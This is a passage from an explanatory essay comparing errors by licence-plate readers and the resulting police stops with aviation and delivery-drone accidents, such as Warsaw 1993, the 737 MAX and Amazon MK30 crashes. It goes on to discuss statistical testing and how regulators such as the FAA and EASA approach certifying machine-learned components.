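At other times, officers run the check and ignore the result. The Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026) reports that a police officer in Gunnison, Colorado, stopped a family at gunpoint after a misread, even though dispatch had twice said the car was not stolen. The department later apologised and stopped responding to Flock alerts. The account comes from a small local outlet, but if it is right, neither better perception nor a better database search would have prevented the stop.

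The number of wrongful stops depends heavily on whether officers check every alert. In the earlier invented figures, there were 100 false alerts and 47.5 true ones per million vehicles. If officers check every alert and catch 95% of the false ones, 5 false alerts remain, about one in ten of those that police act on. If they check only half of the alerts, 52.5 false alerts remain and more than half of the stops are wrongful.

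People can also become less careful when a plate reader's alerts are usually right. A dispatcher who finds that seven alerts in ten are wrong has good reason to check them closely, but an officer may start to trust them if nine in ten are right. A more accurate reader could therefore leave a larger share of its errors for drivers to get corrected.

### What police gain

Besides the 337 recovered vehicles, the Los Angeles auditors found 74 arrests from 68 stops. Roseville's police say plate readers have helped them locate suspects in attempted homicides, stalking cases, armed robberies and burglaries. They also stress that the 71% applies only to automatic alerts. Officers more often use the system to search past sightings for a vehicle connected with a crime.

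Pat Yoes, president of the National Fraternal Order of Police, told CBS News that plate readers matter most when there is an immediate threat to life, such as an abduction. Then, saving a few minutes could justify many false alerts, provided that police check them. Understaffing is another argument for plate readers, as American agencies were operating nearly 10% short of staff, according to a 2024 survey by a police chiefs' association.

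The overall effect on crime is harder to establish. The Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny* summarises a defence by Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, who argues that the cameras reduce crime by helping police catch offenders and by deterring others. Lehman has compiled a database of cases in which the cameras helped. It shares a weakness with the Institute for Justice's list of errors, because both omit ordinary alerts that were neither helpful nor mistaken. The database also cannot show which cases police would have solved without the cameras.

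Flock has claimed that its technology is instrumental in solving 10% of reported crime in the United States. Its own employees carried out the study behind this claim, and two academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, told 404 Media that he would have done things much differently and that police records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. In Oak Park, a civilian oversight board found no evidence that Flock's cameras had played a meaningful role in any criminal investigation since 2022, and the village ended its contract in August 2025.

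The benefit also depends on whether police can handle the alerts. Roseville's 1,427 alerts averaged about two a day, few enough for a dispatcher to examine each one. Los Angeles officers received about 820 a day from Axon's system, including duplicates. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* cites a police report of more than 1.09 million alerts in Oakland, California, during 2025, or about 3,000 a day. Officers there reportedly left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they could not respond to them all, so a stolen car could pass a working camera without police receiving an alert.

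## Flight accidents: learned perception or missing requirements?

Most plate-reader errors came from list entries and police decisions, which would cause errors with or without machine learning. Flight accidents are a better test of whether machine learning adds hazards, because investigators publish the causes and there are fatal accidents involving hand-written flight software to compare them with.

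### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. An A320 slows after touchdown using wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift. Reverse thrust in the air can cause a crash, as it did with a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in Thailand in 1991, so the A320's software blocked reverse thrust until the aircraft had landed.

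The software could not observe a landing directly. Thomas (2018), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, gives the rule that stood in for it. Each of the two main landing-gear struts had to carry at least 6.3 tonnes:

$$\text{landed} = (\text{left load} \ge 6.3\text{ t}) \ \text{and} \ (\text{right load} \ge 6.3\text{ t})$$

The wheel brakes had a separate condition, that the wheels be turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots.

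The rule did not allow for a fast landing on one side in a crosswind, on a flooded runway. The pilots had heard reports of windshear, so they flew faster than usual and touched down on the right wheels first. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*, the right wheels touched 770 metres along the runway and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. By then the aircraft had used more than half of the 2,800-metre runway. The software released the spoilers and reverse thrust only at that point, and the pilots could not override it. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more because the tyres were sliding on water instead of turning.

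Airbus responded by lowering the threshold from 6.3 tonnes to 2 tonnes. That would have helped at Warsaw only if the left wheels were already touching the runway lightly. An engineering analysis published by the University of Bielefeld supports this possibility, because it describes how extra speed and lift kept the load on the landing gear very low. If the left wheels were off the ground for nine seconds, a 2-tonne threshold would have blocked reverse thrust for just as long.

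Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, says that the software "operated exactly as designed". Polish investigators put more weight on the crew's decisions after the windshear warnings and treated the braking logic as a contributing factor. Both accounts can be right, because the pilots made the landing harder and the software then prevented them from braking when they needed to.

Thomas also describes a 2008 Learjet 60 crash in South Carolina that killed four people. The aircraft's tyres burst during take-off and the debris damaged sensors on the landing gear, so the software treated the aircraft as airborne. When the pilots commanded reverse thrust, the software increased forward thrust instead.

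### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise more easily when it was already high. Boeing added a control law called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, it worked roughly as follows:

1. Read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from one of the two sensors on the nose.
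2. If the angle is above a limit, tilt the horizontal tail to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees.
3. If the pilots trim the nose back up and the reading is still too high five seconds later, do it again.

The rule did not allow for a sensor that kept giving wrong readings. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a wrong reading from one sensor activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

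As with the pitch loop and its faulty sensor, the hand-written software did what Boeing had specified. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other warnings that a bad sensor sets off at the same time.

In the revised software, MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can no longer push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

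These changes did not complete the repair. In June 2019, pilots from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested a processor fault in a simulator and found that it too could move the tail dangerously. Boeing then redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers check each other. Boeing also had to move wiring, and airlines had to retrain pilots. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it.

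### Two drones that shut down in the air

Delivery drones depend more heavily on onboard perception. Amazon's MK30 weighs about 38 kilograms, takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like an aeroplane and drops packages from about 4 metres. Amazon says the drone's perception system uses machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. A separate computer monitors the main flight controller and can hand over to a backup.

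On 16 December 2024, an MK30 was returning to its landing pad at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. About 66 metres above the ground it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same from about 56 metres. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power (reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report based on NTSB documents, adds that readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, caused the software to register the drones as having landed.

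Accounts disagree about why the lidar was wrong. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain, and DroneDJ (2025) repeated this. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The evidence that the software update contributed is therefore stronger than the evidence that rain did.

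Three people familiar with the drones also told Bloomberg that the previous model, the MK27, had a safeguard that the MK30 lacked. Two metal prongs under the MK27, called squat switches, were pushed in when it touched the ground. One of the three said that the MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors indicated one. Under that rule, two working switches would have overridden a faulty lidar. Amazon called the reporting misleading, said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and rejected the assumption that the older system would have prevented the crashes.

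The Pendleton drones' software registered a landing while the drones were still in the air, whereas the A320's software at Warsaw took too long to register that the aircraft had landed. Requiring more sensors to agree makes false landing detections less likely but late ones more likely. Any landing rule has to balance these two errors, whether engineers write it or a model learns it.

Neither the NTSB's probable cause finding nor Amazon's statements specify whether the updated software was learned or hand-written, so the crashes can't count as evidence for or against learned perception.

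Amazon later said it had combined several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident. In January 2025 it paused deliveries, citing a separate concern that desert dust could disturb the altitude sensors. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that Amazon tested its changes in more than 5,000 flights, and that the FAA approved on 12 March a test plan covering the altitude-sensing updates.

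### A test with two obstacles

On 21 February 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone crashed at Pendleton after correctly detecting another drone. Amazon was testing how the MK30 makes an emergency landing, and its staff had placed a cart in the delivery area. While the MK30 hovered there, an employee deliberately flew the other drone above it. The MK30 descended to avoid that drone but hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

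The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, and Amazon reported no mechanical fault. The report does not establish whether the MK30 failed to detect the cart or detected it and gave priority to avoiding the drone above. Those faults would need different repairs. Better training data might help the drone detect a cart, but a bad choice between two obstacles might come from a hand-written rule.

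### Two strikes on one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within ten minutes. The investigators' factual accounts, republished in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
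| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49 | It hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:58 | It hits the crane |

The crews normally scanned in the morning and around midday, so a crane that went up after the first scan could go unnoticed for hours. The operator estimated that this crane reached about 60 metres, close to the drones' planned altitude. The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped, so a rule to suspend launches on a route after a drone is lost there would have prevented the second strike.

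We do not know what the drones' cameras detected. Amazon says they look for other aircraft during flight and for obstacles during the delivery descent, so it is unclear whether the MK30 was supposed to detect a crane while cruising. If it was, its perception failed twice in good visibility. Otherwise, the drones may have worked as designed, and the designers relied on a scan that could not cover the whole morning. The factual accounts do not report a cause or whether a learned component erred.

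*NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported the day after the crashes that Amazon had paused its Arizona deliveries and would resume them on Friday, two days after the crashes. According to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*, the company said it had found no problem with the drones or their technology, and it added visual inspections for cranes, which changed the procedure but not the software. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to a systemic problem.

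### Cables above back gardens

On 20 November 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone delivered shampoo to a back garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan. As it climbed away, it hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage and became tangled in power lines, according to a preliminary FAA notice described in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026). The customer said the cable knocked off one of the drone's propellers. Nobody was injured.

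On 18 November 2025, another MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing away from a delivery. The drone landed itself with minor damage.

In 2019, when it presented an earlier drone design, Amazon called wire detection "one of the hardest challenges for low-altitude flights" and said its drones could recognise and avoid wires when descending into a garden and when leaving it. That design used stereo vision, which calculates distance by comparing views from different positions, to find fixed objects such as chimneys, and machine learning to find moving ones. The part that avoided cables may therefore not have been learned, and the MK30 may divide these tasks differently.

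No published finding explains the Michigan crash. The drone may have failed to detect the cable, detected it too late, or been blown into it while following an otherwise clear path. On 25 November, the NTSB told Gizmodo that it had not decided whether to investigate, although Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* says that both the NTSB and the FAA are investigating. The NTSB did not investigate the Waco strike, which it classed as a "non-action event". If it also declines to investigate minor strikes in future, outsiders will have little chance of learning which component was at fault.

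### Finding and repairing the fault

The airliner accidents and the December crashes at Pendleton are the cases in which investigators traced the problem to software. They can be compared by how well engineers could find and repair the fault.

| | Warsaw | 737 MAX | Pendleton, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What erred | A hand-written rule | A sensor, and a hand-written rule that trusted it | An altitude indication after a software update, of unknown type |
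| Traced to a line or rule? | Yes, the conditions for "landed" | Yes, the use of one sensor and the repeated commands | To an update, but to no published rule |
| Reproduced? | Yes, the same loads always give the same answer | Yes, in simulators | Two drones did the same thing within four minutes |
| Did the fix stay local? | Yes, Airbus changed a threshold | No, it spread to computers, wiring and training | No, Amazon changed how several sensors work together |
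| Could engineers show that nothing else changed? | Yes, for the output of the rule | Only after a long review of the aircraft | Amazon has published no such evidence |

The table has no answers for the crane and cable strikes, so the drone accidents can't show that learned components are harder to repair. TaxiNet, the simulated taxiing system that sometimes steered towards a marking at the runway's side, is a better example of a known learned fault. Chakraborty and colleagues could reproduce that failure at will, because a frozen network gives the same output for the same image. They could also identify the marking that caused it, but they had no line of code to correct.

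A fault in a learned component is therefore not necessarily harder to reproduce, if the aircraft records its images. Learned and conventional components differ more in how easily engineers can tell what a repair has changed.

At Warsaw, the old rule and the new one both depend on the smaller of the two strut loads, *m*. They give different answers only when

$$2 \le m < 6.3 \text{ tonnes}$$

An engineer can prove on paper that every landing outside that range gets the same answer as before, including landings nobody has thought of. The engineer still has to ask whether an aircraft in that range might be bouncing back into the air with reverse thrust available, but knows which range to check.

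Engineers can know exactly what has changed in a system and still not understand the consequences. Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. During development it extended the system to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. The new limit was in the specification, but the safety assessment did not adequately consider what repeated movements of that size would do if a sensor was faulty.

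### Why retraining changes other answers

A network uses the same numbers to process every image and has no separate threshold for each situation, so changing those numbers to correct one answer can change other answers.

A detector with only two adjustable numbers is enough to show this. Suppose it gives each strip of ground a score from the straightness of its edges and the clarity of its painted markings, both measured from 0 to 1:

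$$\text{score} = a \times \text{edges} + b \times \text{markings}$$

The detector reports a runway if the score is at least 1. Before retraining, *a* and *b* are both 0.6, and the detector misses a snow-covered runway in one image. The developers then retrain it on that image alone, which raises each number in proportion to the feature it multiplies, until *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.66.

| Strip | Edges | Markings | Score before | Score after |
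|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear runway | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.20, runway | 1.56, runway |
| Snowy runway | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.72, missed | 1.03, runway |
| Ploughed taxiway | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72, rejected | 1.01, wrongly accepted |

Retraining has fixed the error on the snowy runway but created a new one on the taxiway. Some numbers get all three images right, such as *a* = 1.05 and *b* = 0, but training would find them only by chance unless the developers include the taxiway in the data. A real detector has millions of adjustable numbers and far more ways to separate two images, so a repair that causes no new errors is more likely to exist but harder to confirm.

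Developers normally mix the new images with the old ones, partly because a network trained only on new examples can lose abilities it had before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. They also rerun the old tests, but a better overall score can hide new errors. If a detector made 500 errors on 10,000 test images before retraining and 400 afterwards, it may have corrected 300 and introduced 200. Comparing the two versions image by image would reveal the new errors, but only for images in the test set. Restarting training from new random values can change even more, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with copies of one classifier.

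A change to one part of a hand-written program can also break a distant part, because the parts share variables, timing and memory. At Pendleton, an update of unknown type left drones unable to tell the air from the ground. Programmers can often limit such effects by keeping functions separate and checking which parts of the program use a value, but they can't contain the effects of retraining a whole network this way.

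Engineers can avoid retraining the network by adding a rule around it. For example, a landing system could reject any position over a known taxiway, if it had a reliable second source of position. The effect of this rule would be as easy to trace as that of the change after Warsaw, but the detector would still confuse the taxiway with the runway.

### What learned flight gains

Despite these difficulties, trained software can fly a drone skilfully. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in knockout races in Abu Dhabi. It carried a single forward-facing camera, and a neural network sent commands directly to its motors. The university reported a top speed of 95.8 kilometres per hour. The drone had to fly at the limits of its motors while working out its position from blurred images, with little time to correct a mistake. However, the course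 was known and there were no bystanders, so the result isn't evidence that the drone is safe.

Learned perception lets delivery drones detect objects that are not on any map, such as the trampolines and clotheslines that Amazon says are missing from satellite images. Drones also need the trained model to recognise a person or an animal from above. Removing the model would eliminate its errors, but the drone could then no longer detect a child in the garden and wait for them to leave.

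The accident rate gives only a rough idea of how well this works. Amazon says its drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day and delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 up to late November. Gil lists two crashes in that period, the one in Michigan and one in February, when a drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, that is at most one listed crash per 100,000 deliveries. The list may be incomplete, and it leaves out near misses. Amazon also has not published results for the same drones on the same routes without trained perception, so there is no baseline for comparison.

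## How much testing can prove, and what regulators require

Counting crashes per delivery doesn't require knowing how a drone's perception works. In principle, counting failures could also make up for a missing specification. If a runway detector worked on enough landing approaches, it would not matter that nobody can define a runway in pixels. The number of approaches needed depends on how rare its failures must be.

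### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When *p* is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

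$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 trials. The earlier estimate for Roseville, where none of 1,011 misreads led to a stop, used the same rule. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. Amazon's two listed crashes in at least 200,000 deliveries are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per 100,000.

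Durand and colleagues allowed their cargo aircraft to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. Demonstrating that the aircraft meets this limit would take 30,000 approaches without a miss, which 40 aircraft each landing twice a day could complete in just over a year.

For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual limit is one failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Demonstrating this rate by testing takes about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying without pause accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so they would need about 342 years. If one failure occurred, they would need about 541 years in total. Retraining the network would restart the count, because the new version could behave differently.

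### How aviation ties rigour to severity

Nobody has tested hand-written flight software for 3 billion hours either, so aviation relies on other evidence. Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. The severity of the effects determines how often the failure may occur and how much development work the software standard, DO-178C, requires. The table below gives the usual limits for large aeroplanes, and its last column applies the rule of three.

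| Effect of a failure | DO-178C level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| No safety effect | E | None | None |

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D, but it does not assign the software a failure rate. Regulators accept meeting these objectives as grounds for confidence. That confidence is well founded for the pitch limiter, because an engineer can read its three rules and work out what it does with any number. Engineers can learn little about a runway detector this way, so its developers rely more on testing, which is practical only for the lower levels.

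Dmitriev and colleagues found a way for a learned component to meet the standard at Level D. They treat the trained network as a set of *low-level requirements*, the detailed instructions from which programmers write code. At Levels A to C, developers must check these requirements and trace them to higher ones, which nobody can do for the millions of numbers in a trained network. Level D does not require this, so developers write and test only the requirements for the component as a whole.

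This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it depends on the standard requiring less scrutiny of Level D software. The same reading would not cover the cargo aircraft's detector, because Durand and colleagues classed a missed runway as "major", which corresponds to Level C.

### What counts as a trial

A camera that takes 25 images a second records 3,000 during a two-minute approach. Ten approaches produce 30,000 images, but these are not independent trials, because if low sun makes the detector fail on one image, it will probably fail on the next. If each approach counts as one trial, ten successes show only that the detector fails on fewer than about one approach in four.

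The trials must also resemble future use, because the calculation holds only for the conditions tested. Suppose a detector completes 30,000 approaches in clear weather without a failure. If 1% of its later approaches are in snow and it fails on half of those, its overall failure rate is 0.5%, fifty times the limit of one in 10,000.

Testers could treat snow as a separate condition. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 in each of ten conditions would take 300,000 approaches, and any condition the testers hadn't thought of would still go untested. Simulators can run that many approaches at low cost, but the result then depends on how closely the simulated snow resembles real snow.

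Someone must also decide whether each output was right, which is feasible for a runway because its corner positions have been surveyed. Statistical testing therefore still needs the part of a specification that defines an acceptable answer, though it doesn't need a description of how a runway looks.

### Asking less of the detector

Designers can reduce the amount of testing by making an accident depend on more than one failure. Suppose an aircraft lands short of the runway only if the camera system gives a dangerously wrong height and a check against the radio altimeter misses the error. If the camera system makes such an error on one approach in 10,000, and the check misses one error in 100,000, the combined rate is

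$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-9}$$

The detector then needs 30,000 successful approaches instead of 3 billion. But multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Ruling out a shared cause by testing the two systems together would again take 3 billion approaches, so engineers have to argue for independence from how the sensors work.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) lists another question for designs with a trusted backup: if the backup can guarantee safety, why isn't it the primary system? A landing system's usual backup, climbing away, can't be the primary system because it doesn't land the aircraft. A designer who can't give a reason like this should probably remove the learned component.

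### What aviation authorities ask for

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned components, because they require any system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, however it is built. But it considers its detailed software guidance inadequate. In ordinary development, each requirement follows from the one above it, and training breaks that chain. The FAA also doubts that the usual failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) will work, since a network's abnormal behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". It suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by further tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

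It also calls for companies to start with functions whose failure would have only minor effects, and to gain experience with small drones and experimental aircraft. It says Level D may be appropriate for a small drone, even for a system that could cause loss of control. Machine learning has already contributed to airborne collision avoidance, an important safety system. The latest standards use risk models developed through machine learning, whereas the older system used scenarios that engineers had designed.

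For higher levels, the FAA and NASA are exploring a more general form of argument called Overarching Properties. Developers argue for three properties:

- **Intent:** the stated behaviour is what people want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the system does what its developers have stated.
- **Innocuity:** anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm.

The FAA describes innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. A runway detector may have learned to respond to snow or taxiway markings in ways nobody intended, and its developers would have to show that this is harmless without knowing everything it has learned. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the approach to a runway-alignment system at Level A, the most demanding. A month earlier, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical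 Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ended in 2024, still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) accepts that requirements may not fully describe a learned component's behaviour, so it asks for other evidence. Applicants must state the operating domain and what the system should not be used for. A runway detector, for example, might be limited to daylight, a minimum visibility and a list of airports. Applicants must also explain how they selected and labelled the data, and show that the data represent the operating domain. The data for a detector approved for winter use would need to include images of snow.

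They must also show that the model *generalises*, meaning it performs well on new images from the domain, and that it is *robust*, meaning it still performs well despite disturbances such as glare or a dirty lens. Delseny and colleagues explain that generalisation needs separate evidence because developers can train only on a sample of the possible inputs, and the choice of sample adds its own error. After approval, operators must watch for declining performance and changes in the data.

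These demands address much of the pessimists' case, because each one produces evidence that an inspector can examine. They do not cover conditions missing from the stated domain. An inspector can ask for more images of snow if the domain includes it, but an unlisted condition such as a repainted taxiway will go untested unless the applicant or the inspector thinks of it.

### Where the rules stood in early December 2026

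European authorities have guidance and a proposal, but no finished rule for learned components. EASA published its current guidance, which the agency says is not yet definitive, in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and its worked examples include Daedalean's landing guidance and a Boeing system for automatic taxiing. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next version, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

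EASA's rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025 and responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes it as the first of two proposals, the second of which will apply the first's general framework to each area of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal as the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for AI in all sectors of aviation, with new requirements instead of adaptations of existing rules.

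Industry has been writing a common method of compliance. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, drafted a standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the same month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a companion study of reinforcement learning with a target of mid-2027.

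The FAA's roadmap is a plan, not a rule. In it, the FAA scheduled papers on settled policy for particular uses for early 2026 but gave no date for formal advisory circulars. It estimated that agreed methods for high-criticality components might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. Until general criteria exist, the FAA agrees with each company separately on what evidence is needed. This lets a first applicant proceed, but a second cannot be sure the same evidence will be enough.

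For the systems described earlier, the position is roughly as follows.

| Use | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Camera guidance that a pilot follows | Within the scope of European guidance and the proposed rule |
| Automatic landing under a pilot's supervision | Within the same scope, but with more severe failures to address |
| Landing with no pilot involved | In Europe's draft guidance, but outside its proposed rule |
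| A flight controller trained by reinforcement learning | In Europe's draft guidance, but outside its proposed rule |
| A network that keeps learning in flight | A research topic for the FAA, with lower priority |

An exclusion in these documents mostly means that an applicant has no agreed way to show that the system is safe. None of the documents permanently bans a use.

Delivery drones come under a different proposal, the FAA's Part 108. It would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which now require case-by-case waivers (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). It would cover drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) with their payload and fly up to 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). Permitted uses would include package delivery, agriculture, surveying and recreation (Knobbe Martens, *Proposed FAA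 Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*). The rule would prohibit flights over open-air assemblies, and PolicyRisk's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators' Sight* adds that it would limit hazardous cargo and flights over densely populated areas.

Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the final Part 108 rule had been under White House review since 10 July 2026, with a legal deadline of 7 December.

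One provision of the FAA's proposal would, in some circumstances, require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. These aircraft are the hardest for a drone to detect because it cannot receive their position by radio. The provision would shift the duty to avoid a collision from the drone's perception system to the pilot, who may find a small drone just as hard to see. Ryan lists exceptions, including aircraft near airports and over the most densely populated areas, where the drone would still have to yield. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January.

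### What the law requires of plate readers

Police can start using a plate reader without the kind of safety approval that an aircraft needs. Most laws on plate readers concern privacy, such as how long police may keep the data and who may search it, though a few also address errors.

Britain's national standards for police plate readers set minimum rates for capturing plates and reading them correctly. California's law, in force since 2016, requires each agency to publish a policy describing "reasonable measures" to ensure accuracy and correct errors, but it sets no maximum error rate. A minimum reading rate would limit misreads but would not prevent alerts on a recovered car that is still on the hot list.

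Under a Virginia law in force since July 2025, an alert from a licence-plate reader does not by itself justify stopping a vehicle. The officer must either have independent grounds for suspicion or confirm that the plate or the vehicle's identifying characteristics match the database entry. This requirement should prevent most stops caused by misread characters, but not those caused by outdated entries.

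Courts can impose a similar duty. In 2014 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to hear the claim of Denise Green, whom San Francisco police had held at gunpoint after a plate reader mistook a 3 for a 7. The court said that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself provide the suspicion needed for a stop. Such a ruling gives police a reason to check alerts, but it comes only after a driver has been stopped and has sued.

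Elsewhere, confirmation depends on departmental policy, which is easier to change than state law. The policy is stricter in Roseville than in Los Angeles.

Nebraska's 2018 law requires agencies to report each year how many matches they confirmed and how many proved wrong on further investigation. If every state had collected these figures, they would have settled much of the argument about Flock's accuracy. They still would not show how many wrong matches led to a stop, or whether officers drew their guns.

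None of these rules requires a hazard analysis. The closest equivalent is the data protection impact assessment that British police must carry out before high-risk uses of personal data. It considers risks to people's rights, so a careful author could include wrongful stops, but it need not trace how a misread plate could lead an officer to draw a gun. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires makers of high-risk systems to identify and manage foreseeable risks. Its list of high-risk police uses includes lie detectors and tools for evaluating evidence, but does not name plate readers.

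### Whether the smaller harm justifies lighter rules

Aviation's principles support lighter rules for plate readers, since the FAA warns against imposing burdens out of proportion to the risk. A failed landing can kill everyone on board within seconds, while most false alerts end when a dispatcher or an officer looks at the photograph. A plate reader can always return no result, but an aircraft near the ground does not have that option. Plate readers also help police recover stolen cars and find abducted people, and years of certification would delay those benefits.

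Proportionate regulation still requires rules, and the severity of a false alert depends on what police do next. Aviation regulators classify a failure by its effect. In nearly two-thirds of the wrongful stops that the Institute for Justice first counted, police pointed guns at innocent people. Those stops are not typical of all false alerts, but aviation regulators do not classify a failure as minor because it usually ends well. Unlike airline passengers, who choose to fly and benefit from the flight, drivers do not choose to have their plates read.

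EASA proposes that a software tool used by an aviation company may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output unchecked. The agency adds that merely placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. By that reasoning, a police department could justify a lightly regulated plate reader only if its officers actually confirm every alert.

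Stronger evidence would also be much easier to collect for plate readers than in aviation. If a supplier tested a reader on 100,000 known plates and found 1,000 misreads, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would be about 0.94% to 1.06%. Showing that fewer than one alert in 1,000 leads to a wrongful stop would take about 3,000 independent alerts with no wrongful stops. Los Angeles officers received about 820 alerts a day from their in-car cameras, so the city could gather 3,000 within weeks, even with duplicates removed. But it could not currently calculate the rate of wrongful stops, because its records of what officers did after each alert are unreliable.
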